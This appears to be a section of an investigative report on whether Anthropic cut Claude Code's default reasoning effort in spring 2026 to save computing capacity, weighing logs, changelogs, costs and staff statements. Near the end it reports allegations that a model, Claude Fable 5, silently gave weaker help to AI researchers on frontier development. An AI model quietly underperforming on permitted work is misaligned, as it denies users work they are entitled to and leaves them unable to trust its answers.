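To apply the method to Claude, a tester would choose a few fixed programming tasks, some easy and some hard, and keep the effort level and the version of Claude Code constant. The tester would run the tasks around the clock for several weeks and compare the results from weekday mornings, when Anthropic said it was busiest, with those from nights and weekends. The tester would also record response times, which are a rough indication of load at each moment but a better one than the time of day.

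A test would mainly need to measure thinking, because rationing might shorten it well before the answers got worse. API customers can see how many output tokens each request uses, including thinking. Running the same tasks through the API and on a subscription would show whether Anthropic treated the two groups of customers differently. On Opus 4.6, a tester could also repeat the runs with a fixed thinking budget. If thinking fell only in adaptive mode, that would suggest the cause was the model's own decisions about when to think, as in the turns without reasoning that Cherny found.

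A test based on pass rates alone would need far more data. Suppose Claude solves 54 percent of tasks at quiet times and 49 percent at busy ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need about 1,560 runs in each period, which would take about a month at 50 runs a day per period. The test would also have to begin before any suspected change. When Laurenzo filed her complaint in April 2026, it was too late to measure how long Claude had thought about a fixed task in January.

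## Whether the lower default was chosen to save computing capacity

In early March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, although its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium. It is not disputed that Anthropic made this change, but whether a shortage of chips was among its reasons is unresolved. Session logs can show that Claude thought less, but not why.

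### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic and its staff explained the change at least four times in seven weeks.

| When | Where | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Release note | "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" |
| 6 April | Cherny's reply to Laurenzo | Token efficiency and shorter waits |
| By mid-April | Cherny on X | Users' feedback that Claude consumed too many tokens |
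| 23 April | Postmortem | Waits so long that the program seemed frozen, high token use, and usage limits that ran out sooner |

These reasons are compatible, but Anthropic's emphasis changed. It mentioned only speed in the March release note, which NewReleases reproduced. Token use became prominent in April, after users had begun to complain about quality. Anthropic did not mention its own computing capacity in any of the four explanations, and it told Axios that the change had nothing to do with compute constraints.

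Cherny, posting as bcherny, came closest to mentioning computing capacity when he placed medium effort on an "intelligence-latency/cost curve", but he did not say whose cost he meant. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it offered developers effort controls over "intelligence, speed, and cost", where "cost" plainly meant the developer's bill. Cherny probably meant the same thing, since he went on to discuss what was best "for most users".

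The complaint about long waits is credible. Anthropic had warned at launch, before its outages began to accumulate, that the model's deeper thinking could slow down simple tasks, so the concern predates April.

However, Anthropic had other ways to fix a program that looked frozen besides lowering the default. According to its changelog, Claude Code began showing hints about its thinking sooner during long operations on 14 April, and added a rotating progress message the next day. These changes make a pause look less like a crash without reducing the thinking. In early March, though, Anthropic had hidden the thinking text, which had been a sign that the program was working. Cherny explained that hiding it reduced delays because Claude Code no longer needed summaries of the thinking. Writing summaries presumably takes computing capacity too, so this change may have saved capacity as well as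 time.

The frozen screen alone does not explain the lower default, because a progress message can't shorten a wait or make a subscriber's allowance last longer. Anthropic wanted Claude to use fewer tokens. It has said so, but has described this only as something it did for users.

### Why the motive is hard to read

Suppose, for illustration, that Claude thinks for 3,000 tokens about a request at high effort and 1,200 at medium, and that the server generates 50 tokens a second. At medium effort the user waits 36 seconds less, an API customer pays 4.5 cents less at Opus 4.6 prices, and a subscriber uses less of the five-hour allowance. Generating 1,800 fewer tokens also frees chip time for other users. A company would therefore have chosen medium whether it cared only about shortening waits or only about saving computing capacity, so the choice alone doesn't show which motive it had.

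Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, pointed out that the weaker Claude Code "conveniently" lowered Anthropic's compute load. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something more like 80-fold. But the load would have fallen whatever the reason for the change, so the drop is not evidence that Anthropic made the change to save capacity.

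Anthropic's staff did connect efficiency with demand in another case. VentureBeat reports that when Shihipar announced tighter peak-hour limits on 26 March, he wrote that they were meant "to manage growing demand for Claude" and that the company had found efficiency savings to offset part of the effect on users. Some such savings have no downside for users, such as Anthropic's change on 2 April to shorten the snippets Claude must write to mark where an edit goes. Shihipar did not name the lower default as one of the savings, but his remark shows that, three weeks after lowering it, Anthropic saw using fewer tokens per task as a way to cope with demand.

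Who gained from the change also depended on how much a subscriber used Claude Code. Subscribers who never reached the usage limit consumed less at medium effort, which saved Anthropic computing capacity. Those who reached the limit every day could fit more requests into the same allowance, so Anthropic saved little or nothing. These heavy users did benefit from limits that lasted longer, as Anthropic claimed, although many of them would have preferred fewer and better answers.

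Anthropic's later conduct does not look like an attempt to hide a saving. It brought back the "ultrathink" keyword in the March release, and later added notices and a selector that reminded people they could change the default. Each user who raised it used more computing capacity. This is only moderate evidence, because most people never change a default. Anthropic could invite everyone to raise the effort level and still expect to keep most of the saving, and it did keep most of it.

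### Three readings of the denial

The postmortem's sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models" could mean that Anthropic did not alter the models' weights. The March change is consistent with this reading because it altered only a setting. None of the evidence published in the dispute shows that Anthropic replaced the weights.

The sentence could also mean that Anthropic never makes Claude worse as an end in itself. The March change is consistent with that reading too, but so is almost any business decision. Critics accused Anthropic of accepting worse code to save something, not of wanting bad code.

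If the sentence means that Anthropic never knowingly trades quality for something else, the March change contradicts it, because Anthropic had measured the loss and accepted it. This would be true even if every reason it gave was sincere and no one at the company had considered computing capacity.

Many users probably had this last reading in mind, but taken strictly it would rule out any default below max, since every such default gives up some quality for speed. Opus 4.6 itself launched with high as its default, although max was available. The March change was different because users already had the better setting and Anthropic moved them off it. Cherny acknowledged the awkwardness when he wrote that one of the team's principles was to avoid changing settings on users' behalf.

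Unlike these readings, Shihipar's denial of 11 April depends on whether Anthropic was short of chips, because he said that the company does not degrade its models to better serve demand. If Anthropic lowered the default partly to free computing capacity, his statement was misleading unless he, too, was referring only to the models' weights.

### Who got high effort back first

The reversal of 7 April left out Pro and Max subscribers. It reached them in a later version, which ClaudeKit dates to 22 April (release note in NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*).

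| Date | Customers | How they paid | New default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | API-key and cloud-platform users | By the token | High |
| 7 April | Enterprise | By the token or by the seat | High |
| 7 April | Team | Subscription with usage limits | High |
| 16 April | All plans, on Opus 4.7 only | Both | Xhigh |
| 22 April | Pro and Max, on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Subscription with usage limits | High |

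The delay was shorter for some Max subscribers than the last row suggests. According to Anthropic's digest for that week (2026), Opus 4.7 became the default model on Max and Team Premium, while other users had to select it. A Max subscriber who accepted the new model therefore spent about six weeks on medium effort, compared with seven for a Pro subscriber who stayed with an older model.

The order roughly follows who paid for extra thinking. API customers paid for it, and large enterprise customers had recently moved to pricing based on token use, a change that one analyst cited by Nolan thought could triple heavy users' bills. Pro and Max subscribers, whose extra thinking brought in no extra money, came last. One would expect this order from a company trying to save either chips or money.

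Team customers are the exception, because they also had subscriptions with usage limits but got high effort back on the first day. Anthropic had also spared Team and Enterprise customers from the peak-hour limits in March, so it may have put businesses ahead of individuals. It could have done this to protect its most valuable customers during a shortage, or because it believed professional teams needed better code and minded the delay less. Cherny gave the second explanation on 6 April, when he said that these customers would benefit from more thinking even if it used more tokens and took longer.

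Anthropic's concern for users' limits could explain why Pro subscribers waited, since they were the most likely to run out. It is a much weaker explanation for the delay on Max. Few users on the largest Max plan were close to their limits, which left many with room for longer thinking. Vanik, a user on that plan, had supplied the best-known evidence that these users wanted it. Anthropic's own costs or capacity better explain the delay for the larger Max plans, though an ordinary staged release could also have produced the two-week gap.

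The March release note mentioned only Max and Team subscribers, but the April changelog shows that API-key and Enterprise users also had medium effort by then. Either the note was incomplete or Anthropic extended the change later. Including these users is evidence against the idea that Anthropic merely wanted to spend less on flat-fee subscribers. It is equally consistent with a chip shortage and with a sincere belief that medium effort suited most people.

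### A higher default during the shortage

The strongest evidence against a capacity motive is that on 16 April, with Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised Claude Code's default to xhigh for all plans, a level above the one it had abandoned in March. Users who had never chosen an effort level moved up automatically. In its guide to the new model, Anthropic called xhigh the best setting for most coding tasks and recommended it over max partly because it avoided "runaway token usage".

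The new model also used more tokens in other ways. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in long agent sessions. A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could also produce up to 35 percent more tokens from the same text. According to AI Beat (2026), one outside test measured a 47 percent increase on technical documentation, while the price per token stayed the same.

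This happened while the peak-hour limits were still in force and before the large new supply from SpaceX. If a chip shortage had forced Anthropic to lower the default in March, it is hard to see why the company would choose a more demanding one in April.

The xhigh default shows that capacity did not determine the setting in April, which makes it less likely, but not impossible, that it had done so in March. Anthropic calibrates effort separately for each model, so xhigh on Opus 4.7 need not have used several times as much computing as medium on Opus 4.6. Usage limits also still capped what each subscriber could consume. By mid-April, some users were cancelling over the complaints, so Anthropic could have lowered effort to save capacity in March and decided six weeks later that the saving was not worth the lost subscribers.

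Anthropic was also trying to save tokens in the same release. It allowed more thinking but used the 25-word limit to cut Claude's visible text.

The bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning does not fit well with a coordinated plan to save compute, because it caused cache misses that used up capacity while making Claude worse. But the bug was an accident, so it is not evidence of why the company had lowered the default three weeks earlier.

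Anthropic's later defaults went both up and down. Anthropic (2026) released Opus 4.8 in May with high effort as the default. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the default for that model on the API, where customers pay for all the thinking they get, so a medium default is not in itself a sign of rationing. The comparison is loose because effort levels differ between models and Anthropic was still paying heavily for extra compute in the third quarter.

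### The month that would have cost $42,121

*The Claude Code Nerf* theorizes that flat subscriptions can't pay for full thinking. It bases this on the cost table in the report benvanik posted, which compares an estimated $42,121 of usage in March with $400 in subscriptions. The essay concludes that Anthropic was "economically incapable" of giving such a user the expected quality.

The essay gives the ratio between the two sums as 122, but $42,121 divided by $400 is 105. The 122 comes from a different column of the table, which compares March with February's estimated cost of $345.

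A bigger problem is that the table uses prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, with cache prices in proportion, when Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. At Opus 4.6's prices, the same usage comes to about $14,040, or 35 times the subscription price.

Anthropic's own costs were lower still. In the first half of 2026, serving tokens cost it about 15 percent of its revenue. If the same share applied to Vanik's usage, serving him in March cost roughly $2,100, five times what he paid. The estimate is crude because the 15 percent is an average over very different customers, but Anthropic probably lost a lot of money on subscribers like him.

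Long thinking was not necessarily the reason. Vanik's logs for March contain 62.6 million output tokens, which cost $4,695 at the table's prices, or 11 percent of the total. Thinking is only part of that output, so removing all of the thinking would have directly saved less than 11 percent. Nearly all of the other 89 percent was the cost of reading input, because Claude made 119,341 requests with an average of about 172,000 tokens of context each.

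The true share may be higher. On 8 April, Anthropic changed Claude Code's session files to record final token counts instead of placeholders written while a reply was arriving. Counts from March may therefore understate the output. Thinking had also become much shorter by then, so restoring it would have taken more computing capacity than the March figures suggest. Still, the table mainly describes a user running many agents at once on very long contexts.

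Anthropic's comments about its plans also concern how much subscribers use them. The Decoder quotes Avasare, the company's head of growth, saying that the Max plan predated Claude Code and was "designed for heavy chat usage, that's it". Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry, that people can send only so many prompts a day while automated workloads can multiply without that limit. By May, Anthropic was giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for third-party harnesses, which often run agents automatically.

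Usage limits and credits address that problem directly. A lower default does little, because the heaviest users are the most likely to override it and context accounts for the largest share of their usage. The essay also predicted that full reasoning would become a more expensive tier, with different defaults for subscribers and enterprises. That was true for 15 days in April, until Anthropic made high effort the default for Pro and Max subscribers as well.

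### Whether less thinking saved anything

According to Vanik's report, the retries that follow shallow thinking use more computing than the missing thinking would have. The report estimates that the degraded model used 15 to 20 times as much compute for each useful result. If this is right, a company short of chips should want its heaviest users to get more thinking, which counts against the idea that the lower default was meant to save capacity.

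That estimate depends on the comparison with February, when the logs have gaps and show only 1,498 API requests for 5,608 prompts. The report marks its January request count as incomplete, but not its February count.

The report's other figures confirm that data are missing. The counts of edits imply that Claude made about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February. Even if all 1,498 requests recorded for February had fallen in those two weeks, each would have had to contain more than ten tool calls. The report also attributes 191,000 lines of merged code to these requests, but it records only 970,000 output tokens for the month. That is about five tokens per line, including Claude's thinking and explanations.

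If each February prompt had produced one request, requests would have risen 21-fold instead of 80-fold. If each had produced five, as in a small bug fix, February would have had about 28,000 requests and the rise would be 4.3-fold. Vanik attributes a five- to tenfold increase to running more agents on more projects, so at five requests per prompt, that expansion would explain the whole rise and leave no waste to attribute to poor thinking. The "122x" rise in cost would then shrink to about 6.5x.

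The argument's logic is stronger than its numbers. The report compares a model that uses 2,000 thinking tokens and succeeds on the first request with one that uses 200 per request and needs ten requests. Both use 2,000 thinking tokens in total, so the difference in cost comes from rereading the context with each request. At Opus 4.6's price for cached input, reading Vanik's average context once costs 8.6 cents. Excluding visible replies, the single request costs 13.6 cents and the ten requests cost 91 cents in total.

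In this example, the saving disappears once the model, thinking less, needs an average of 1.5 requests to do what it would otherwise do in one. On a short task with little context, it could make many more attempts before the saving disappeared. Prices are an imperfect guide to chip time, but they suggest that cutting thinking saved computing capacity on small jobs and not in sessions like Vanik's.

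The net effect on Anthropic's computing use depends on the mix of work, which the company has not published. One Hacker News commenter guessed that most people use Claude Code to fix website interfaces and prefer a quick answer. Another did not notice the new default until the quality collapsed, and then spent perhaps a day repairing the damage, which would not show up in Anthropic's computing costs.

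The retry argument can't rule out a capacity motive, because Anthropic's reasons in March depended on what it expected then. If Anthropic trusted its own tests of medium effort, it would have expected to save capacity, whether or not it later did.

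## What users were told and what they could check

Anthropic announced the lower default on 4 March, the day it says it made the change, so the phrase "without user notice" in IBTimes UK's headline is wrong about that change. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had made it "quietly", which is easier to defend, because many users missed the notices and the release note did not mention any loss of quality.

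### Notices of the lower default

| Date | Notice | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Changelog entry | Readers of the release notes |
| At the rollout | Dialog with a chance to opt out; effort level shown the first few times the program opened | People using Claude Code interactively |
| 5 March | Effort level added to the logo and the progress animation | Interactive users who had updated |
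| 6 March | Cherny's post on X about changing the setting | People who came across the post |
| 10 March | Brief notification of the effort level, replacing a permanent icon | Interactive users who had updated |
| Not dated | Start-up notices and an effort selector | Interactive users |

The dialog probably reached the most people, since few programmers read release notes. Cherny, posting as bcherny, described it as a way to tell users about the change, and Anthropic wrote that the dialog explained the reasons for it. Neither reproduced the dialog's text or said how many people saw it.

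Nolan reports that many users complained that Anthropic had not highlighted the change. One of the programmers who replied to Cherny on Hacker News learned of it only after the quality of Claude's work had collapsed. These complaints don't prove that the dialog failed to appear, because people often dismiss messages without reading them. But some users could not have seen it, because nobody is at the screen when a script runs Claude Code unattended, and the same is true of many programs built on the Agent SDK.

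In the March changelog entry, Anthropic also left out some of the affected plans and did not mention that the default had been high or that the change applied to Sonnet 4.6 as well as Opus 4.6. A Pro subscriber who used Sonnet and read the entry carefully would have had no reason to think the change affected them. On 23 April, 50 days after the change, Anthropic published its finding that medium effort was slightly less intelligent.

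Six days after lowering the default effort level, Anthropic removed the max level from Claude Code. The same update fixed a bug that could reset the effort level a user chose when starting the program. Until then, someone could have asked for high effort and worked at medium without realising it. Anthropic had restored max by 6 April, when Cherny recommended it to people who wanted more thinking.

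Even users who knew about the setting found it confusing. In the discussion under bcherny's post, one person counted four ways to change settings. Cherny confirmed to another that users could save "high" as their default but had to choose "max" again for each conversation. A third user reported getting around this with an environment variable.

Nolan reported on 14 April that people who used Cowork or the Claude desktop app on a Pro plan could not change the effort level. The postmortem lists Cowork among the affected products, so these users would have learned from a better notice why their results had changed, but their only remedy would have been to move to Claude Code in the terminal.

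Anthropic found that most users kept medium effort, but this does not show whether the notices worked. They may have read the notices and been content with medium, or they may never have taken the notices in. Anthropic could separate the two groups by comparing people who had seen the dialog with those who had not, but has published no such comparison.

### Changes missing from the release notes

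Nolan reports that before the postmortem, Anthropic's executives defended the company by saying that the changes were in its public changelog. The changelog did include the lower default reasoning effort, but not everything that Anthropic later blamed for the decline.

On 10 April, Anthropic fixed the bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's changelog lists more than 40 changes for that version, but none describes the fix. It lists more than 30 for 16 April, but none mentions the 25-word limit. "Quietly" describes these changes better than it describes the lower default, because users could not have learned from the changelog why Claude had become forgetful in late March or terse in mid-April.

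Anthropic may regard the system prompt as internal tuning that does not belong in a list of features and fixes. By 10 April it had found the bug behind a fault that users had been reporting, but it waited 13 days to explain it. It may have wanted to finish investigating first. Anthropic wrote that it had been looking into reports since early March and had at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

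Anthropic also disclosed the fault in adaptive thinking where users could easily miss it, in a Hacker News comment that Cherny posted after the company had closed Laurenzo's complaint on GitHub. A user called nayroclade asked him why he had not posted the finding on GitHub too, since not everyone reads Hacker News. Another user defended him, pointing out that the finding relied on data that had arrived hours after his first reply.

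In the postmortem, Anthropic announced a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and promised to post the same updates in central GitHub threads. These updates would help users understand deliberate changes, such as the lower default reasoning effort, but would help less with faults that Anthropic had not yet recognised.

### The hidden thinking text

Users also lost their most direct way of checking Claude's thinking just as the lower default took effect. Once thinking redaction began, Claude Code by default received only a signature for each thinking block, with no readable text.

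The change spread over a week. In the logs that benvanik analysed, 1.5 percent of thinking blocks had no text on 5 March, the day after Anthropic lowered the default. The share was about 25 percent on 7 March, 58 percent on 8 March and 100 percent from 12 March. The report cites this as evidence of a staged release. That is likely, although sessions left open on an older version could have made the change look gradual. Anthropic's changelog entries for those days do not mention the change.

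A month later, Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote that Anthropic hid the text because most people don't look at it. He described this as "a UI-only change", meaning that it affected the interface but not the thinking or its budget.

benvanik recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and found that no thinking text arrived. The servers had stopped sending it, so describing the change as only a matter of what Claude Code displayed is too narrow. But Cherny's main point, that Claude was thinking as before, could still be true.

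The evidence modestly favours him. In Vanik's logs, the estimated length of a thinking block was about the same just before and just after the redaction. The internal name of the change also contains the date 12 February, almost three weeks before Anthropic lowered the default, so the company probably did not create the change to conceal that decision. But the date is close to the start of the February decline in Vanik's logs, which is one reason suspicion persisted.

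Users could not confirm Cherny's statement for themselves in March, because every available measure had a flaw:

- **The text.** A setting brought it back, but only as a summary. A summary can show that Claude thought on a given turn, but its length is a poor guide to how long Claude thought. The text that users saw before March was apparently also a summary, since Cherny wrote that hiding it made summaries unnecessary.
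- **The signature.** Its length followed the length of the text closely in Vanik's logs, but only Anthropic knows how its servers build it.
- **The token count.** A reply's output count includes its thinking, but Claude Code's session files did not reliably record the final count until 8 April.
- **The waiting time.** A short wait may mean less thinking or a less busy server.

Anthropic had much better information than users did. When JamesSwift sent in his five sessions, Cherny could see the effort level on every request and which turns had no reasoning. A user with the default settings had to send Anthropic a conversation to find out whether Claude had done any reasoning in it.

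Hiding Claude's thinking could also have made results worse without shortening it. Under bcherny's post, Wowfunhappy described reading the thinking and stopping Claude when it went in the wrong direction. Another user, gck1, had programs that monitored unattended agents' thinking and interrupted them at phrases such as "pre-existing issue". After the redaction, such a program would have had no text to check unless its owner turned the summaries back on. Mistakes that these users once caught early would then have reached their code.

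Others in the discussion doubted that the text was very useful. One cited Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints planted in a question but mentioned them in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time. The text is therefore an unreliable record of why a model gave an answer, though that matters less in a dispute about how much Claude thought. Several users suspected that Anthropic's real reason for hiding the text was to stop competitors from training models on it. That motive would be unrelated to a chip shortage, but Cherny did not mention it and nobody offered evidence for it.

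### Counting the thinking tokens

The report that benvanik posted proposed that Anthropic add the number of thinking tokens to the usage figures the API already returned with every reply. This would let users monitor whether their requests "are getting the reasoning depth they need" without requiring Anthropic to reveal any thinking.

Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a field in each API response that now gives that count, the number of billed output tokens Claude used for internal reasoning. Anthropic added support for the field to one of its programming libraries on 28 May 2026, eight weeks after Laurenzo filed the request. If a reply uses 3,300 output tokens and the field shows 3,000, the visible part took 300. If the same task shows 600 thinking tokens a week later, the user knows that Claude thought less, even if the reasoning text is hidden.

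The token count still comes from Anthropic, so it is not fully independent. But API customers pay for these tokens, and a false count would make their bills wrong. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to be accurate about the count than about an unmeasured statement on a forum. The count cannot settle what happened in spring, because it is not available for requests made before it was introduced.

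Anthropic also made other parts of the system easier to inspect:

- On 4 April, Anthropic gave subscribers a breakdown of how much of their usage came from the prompt cache.
- On 16 April, it added a setting that records the full requests Claude Code sends and the full responses it receives. A user can read the effort value there instead of relying on the label on the screen.
- On 13 May, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes, it began testing a tool that tells API customers why a request missed the cache. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning had caused misses of this kind.

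The announcement of Opus 4.8 on 28 May was more informative than the March note. Anthropic stated that the default effort level was high in every product, including Claude Code, and that the model would reason only on turns that needed it, wasting fewer thinking tokens than Opus 4.7 at the same effort level. A drop in thinking tokens after an upgrade therefore does not prove hidden rationing. To check for rationing, a user has to compare token counts for the same model at the same setting.

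Users can now measure Claude's thinking more easily than they can control it, because Anthropic's API rejects fixed thinking budgets on Opus 4.7 and later models. The report that benvanik posted also included a request for a more expensive tier with guaranteed deep thinking. Setting an effort level does not provide that guarantee.

### Fable 5 and the silent limits

On 10 June 2026, Fortune published an article by Sharon Goldman with a headline that included an accusation of "secret sabotage" against Anthropic. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, was silently limiting the help it gave AI researchers and developers with frontier AI development. Anthropic gave a reason other than a compute shortage for these limits.

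It is unclear whether the April statement "We never intentionally degrade our models" covers this case. A researcher who receives a deliberately weaker answer without warning could reasonably call that degradation. Anthropic could reply that restricting one kind of work is different from making a model worse in general. On that reading, the April statement does not promise that users will always get the model's best effort, or a warning when they don't.

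Anthropic already had a more open way to withhold help. Two weeks earlier, it had published documentation for a field that explains a refusal, with categories for cybersecurity and biology. A programmer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or use another tool, while one whose request is silently limited may accept the weaker answer as the best the model can do.

The case weakens one defence of Anthropic in the April dispute, that a company that presents itself as unusually open would have told users about any deliberate limit. It is not evidence that Anthropic rationed thinking in spring. The case involved a different model, its limits applied to a particular subject rather than to busy hours, and their stated purpose was not to save compute.

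### When "high" became 10

In August 2026, users found that an experiment was sending "high" effort to the server as the number 10. This looked alarming because Cherny had said in April that medium effort on Opus 4.6 was 85. Shihipar replied that the scale had changed but performance was the same.

His explanation is plausible. The same number can mean different amounts of effort on different scales, so the discovery shows neither that Claude was thinking less nor that its performance stayed the same. Users could see what Claude Code sent, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model did with it.

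Unlike in March, an outsider could have tested the reply, because by August the API reported thinking tokens. They could have run the same tasks with the old and new values and compared the token counts and results. Similar counts and results would have supported Shihipar, and a large drop in both would have counted against him.

The episode shows that Anthropic could change how effort worked for some users without changing the label on their screens. Anthropic would need the same ability to ration effort based on load. But the episode does not show that Anthropic used that ability in spring to save capacity, and testing a change of scale before a wider release is ordinary.

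### What an outsider can verify

Anthropic's account is easiest to check where it concerns software on the user's own machine, such as the system prompt. One user in the discussion under bcherny's post found the prompt's text inside the installed program, and others were already editing it. Anyone who had looked there between 16 and 20 April could have read the 25-word limit.

The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning also left evidence in users' traffic. Anthropic published the name of the instruction that Claude Code kept sending, so anyone who had recorded their traffic between 26 March and 10 April could look for it. Few users keep such records, but Vanik's recordings show that it was possible.

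| Anthropic's statement | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| It lowered the default in March and raised it again in April | The changelog, which also shows that Pro and Max had to wait |
| Medium effort was only slightly less intelligent | The user's own tests at both levels, but not Anthropic's results |
| A bug kept clearing Claude's earlier thinking | Recorded requests from the affected weeks |
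| The length limit lowered one evaluation by 3 percent | The wording of the limit, but not the result, because Anthropic did not name the evaluation |
| Redaction did not change how much Claude thought | Signature lengths, which are indirect |
| The API and the inference layer were unaffected | Outside benchmarks, which can miss small or brief changes |
| Compute constraints played no part in the lower default | Nothing outside Anthropic |

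The statements that matter most to the scarcity claim are the hardest to check, but Anthropic could make one of them much easier to test. If the records that Cherny consulted for JamesSwift's sessions also include thinking-token counts, Anthropic could publish hourly averages for February to April by model, plan and effort level without revealing anyone's conversations. For similar work at a fixed effort level, a regular dip at peak hours would support the charge of load-based rationing, and steady averages would count strongly against it. An outsider would still need the company's internal discussions from before 4 March to learn why Anthropic lowered the default.
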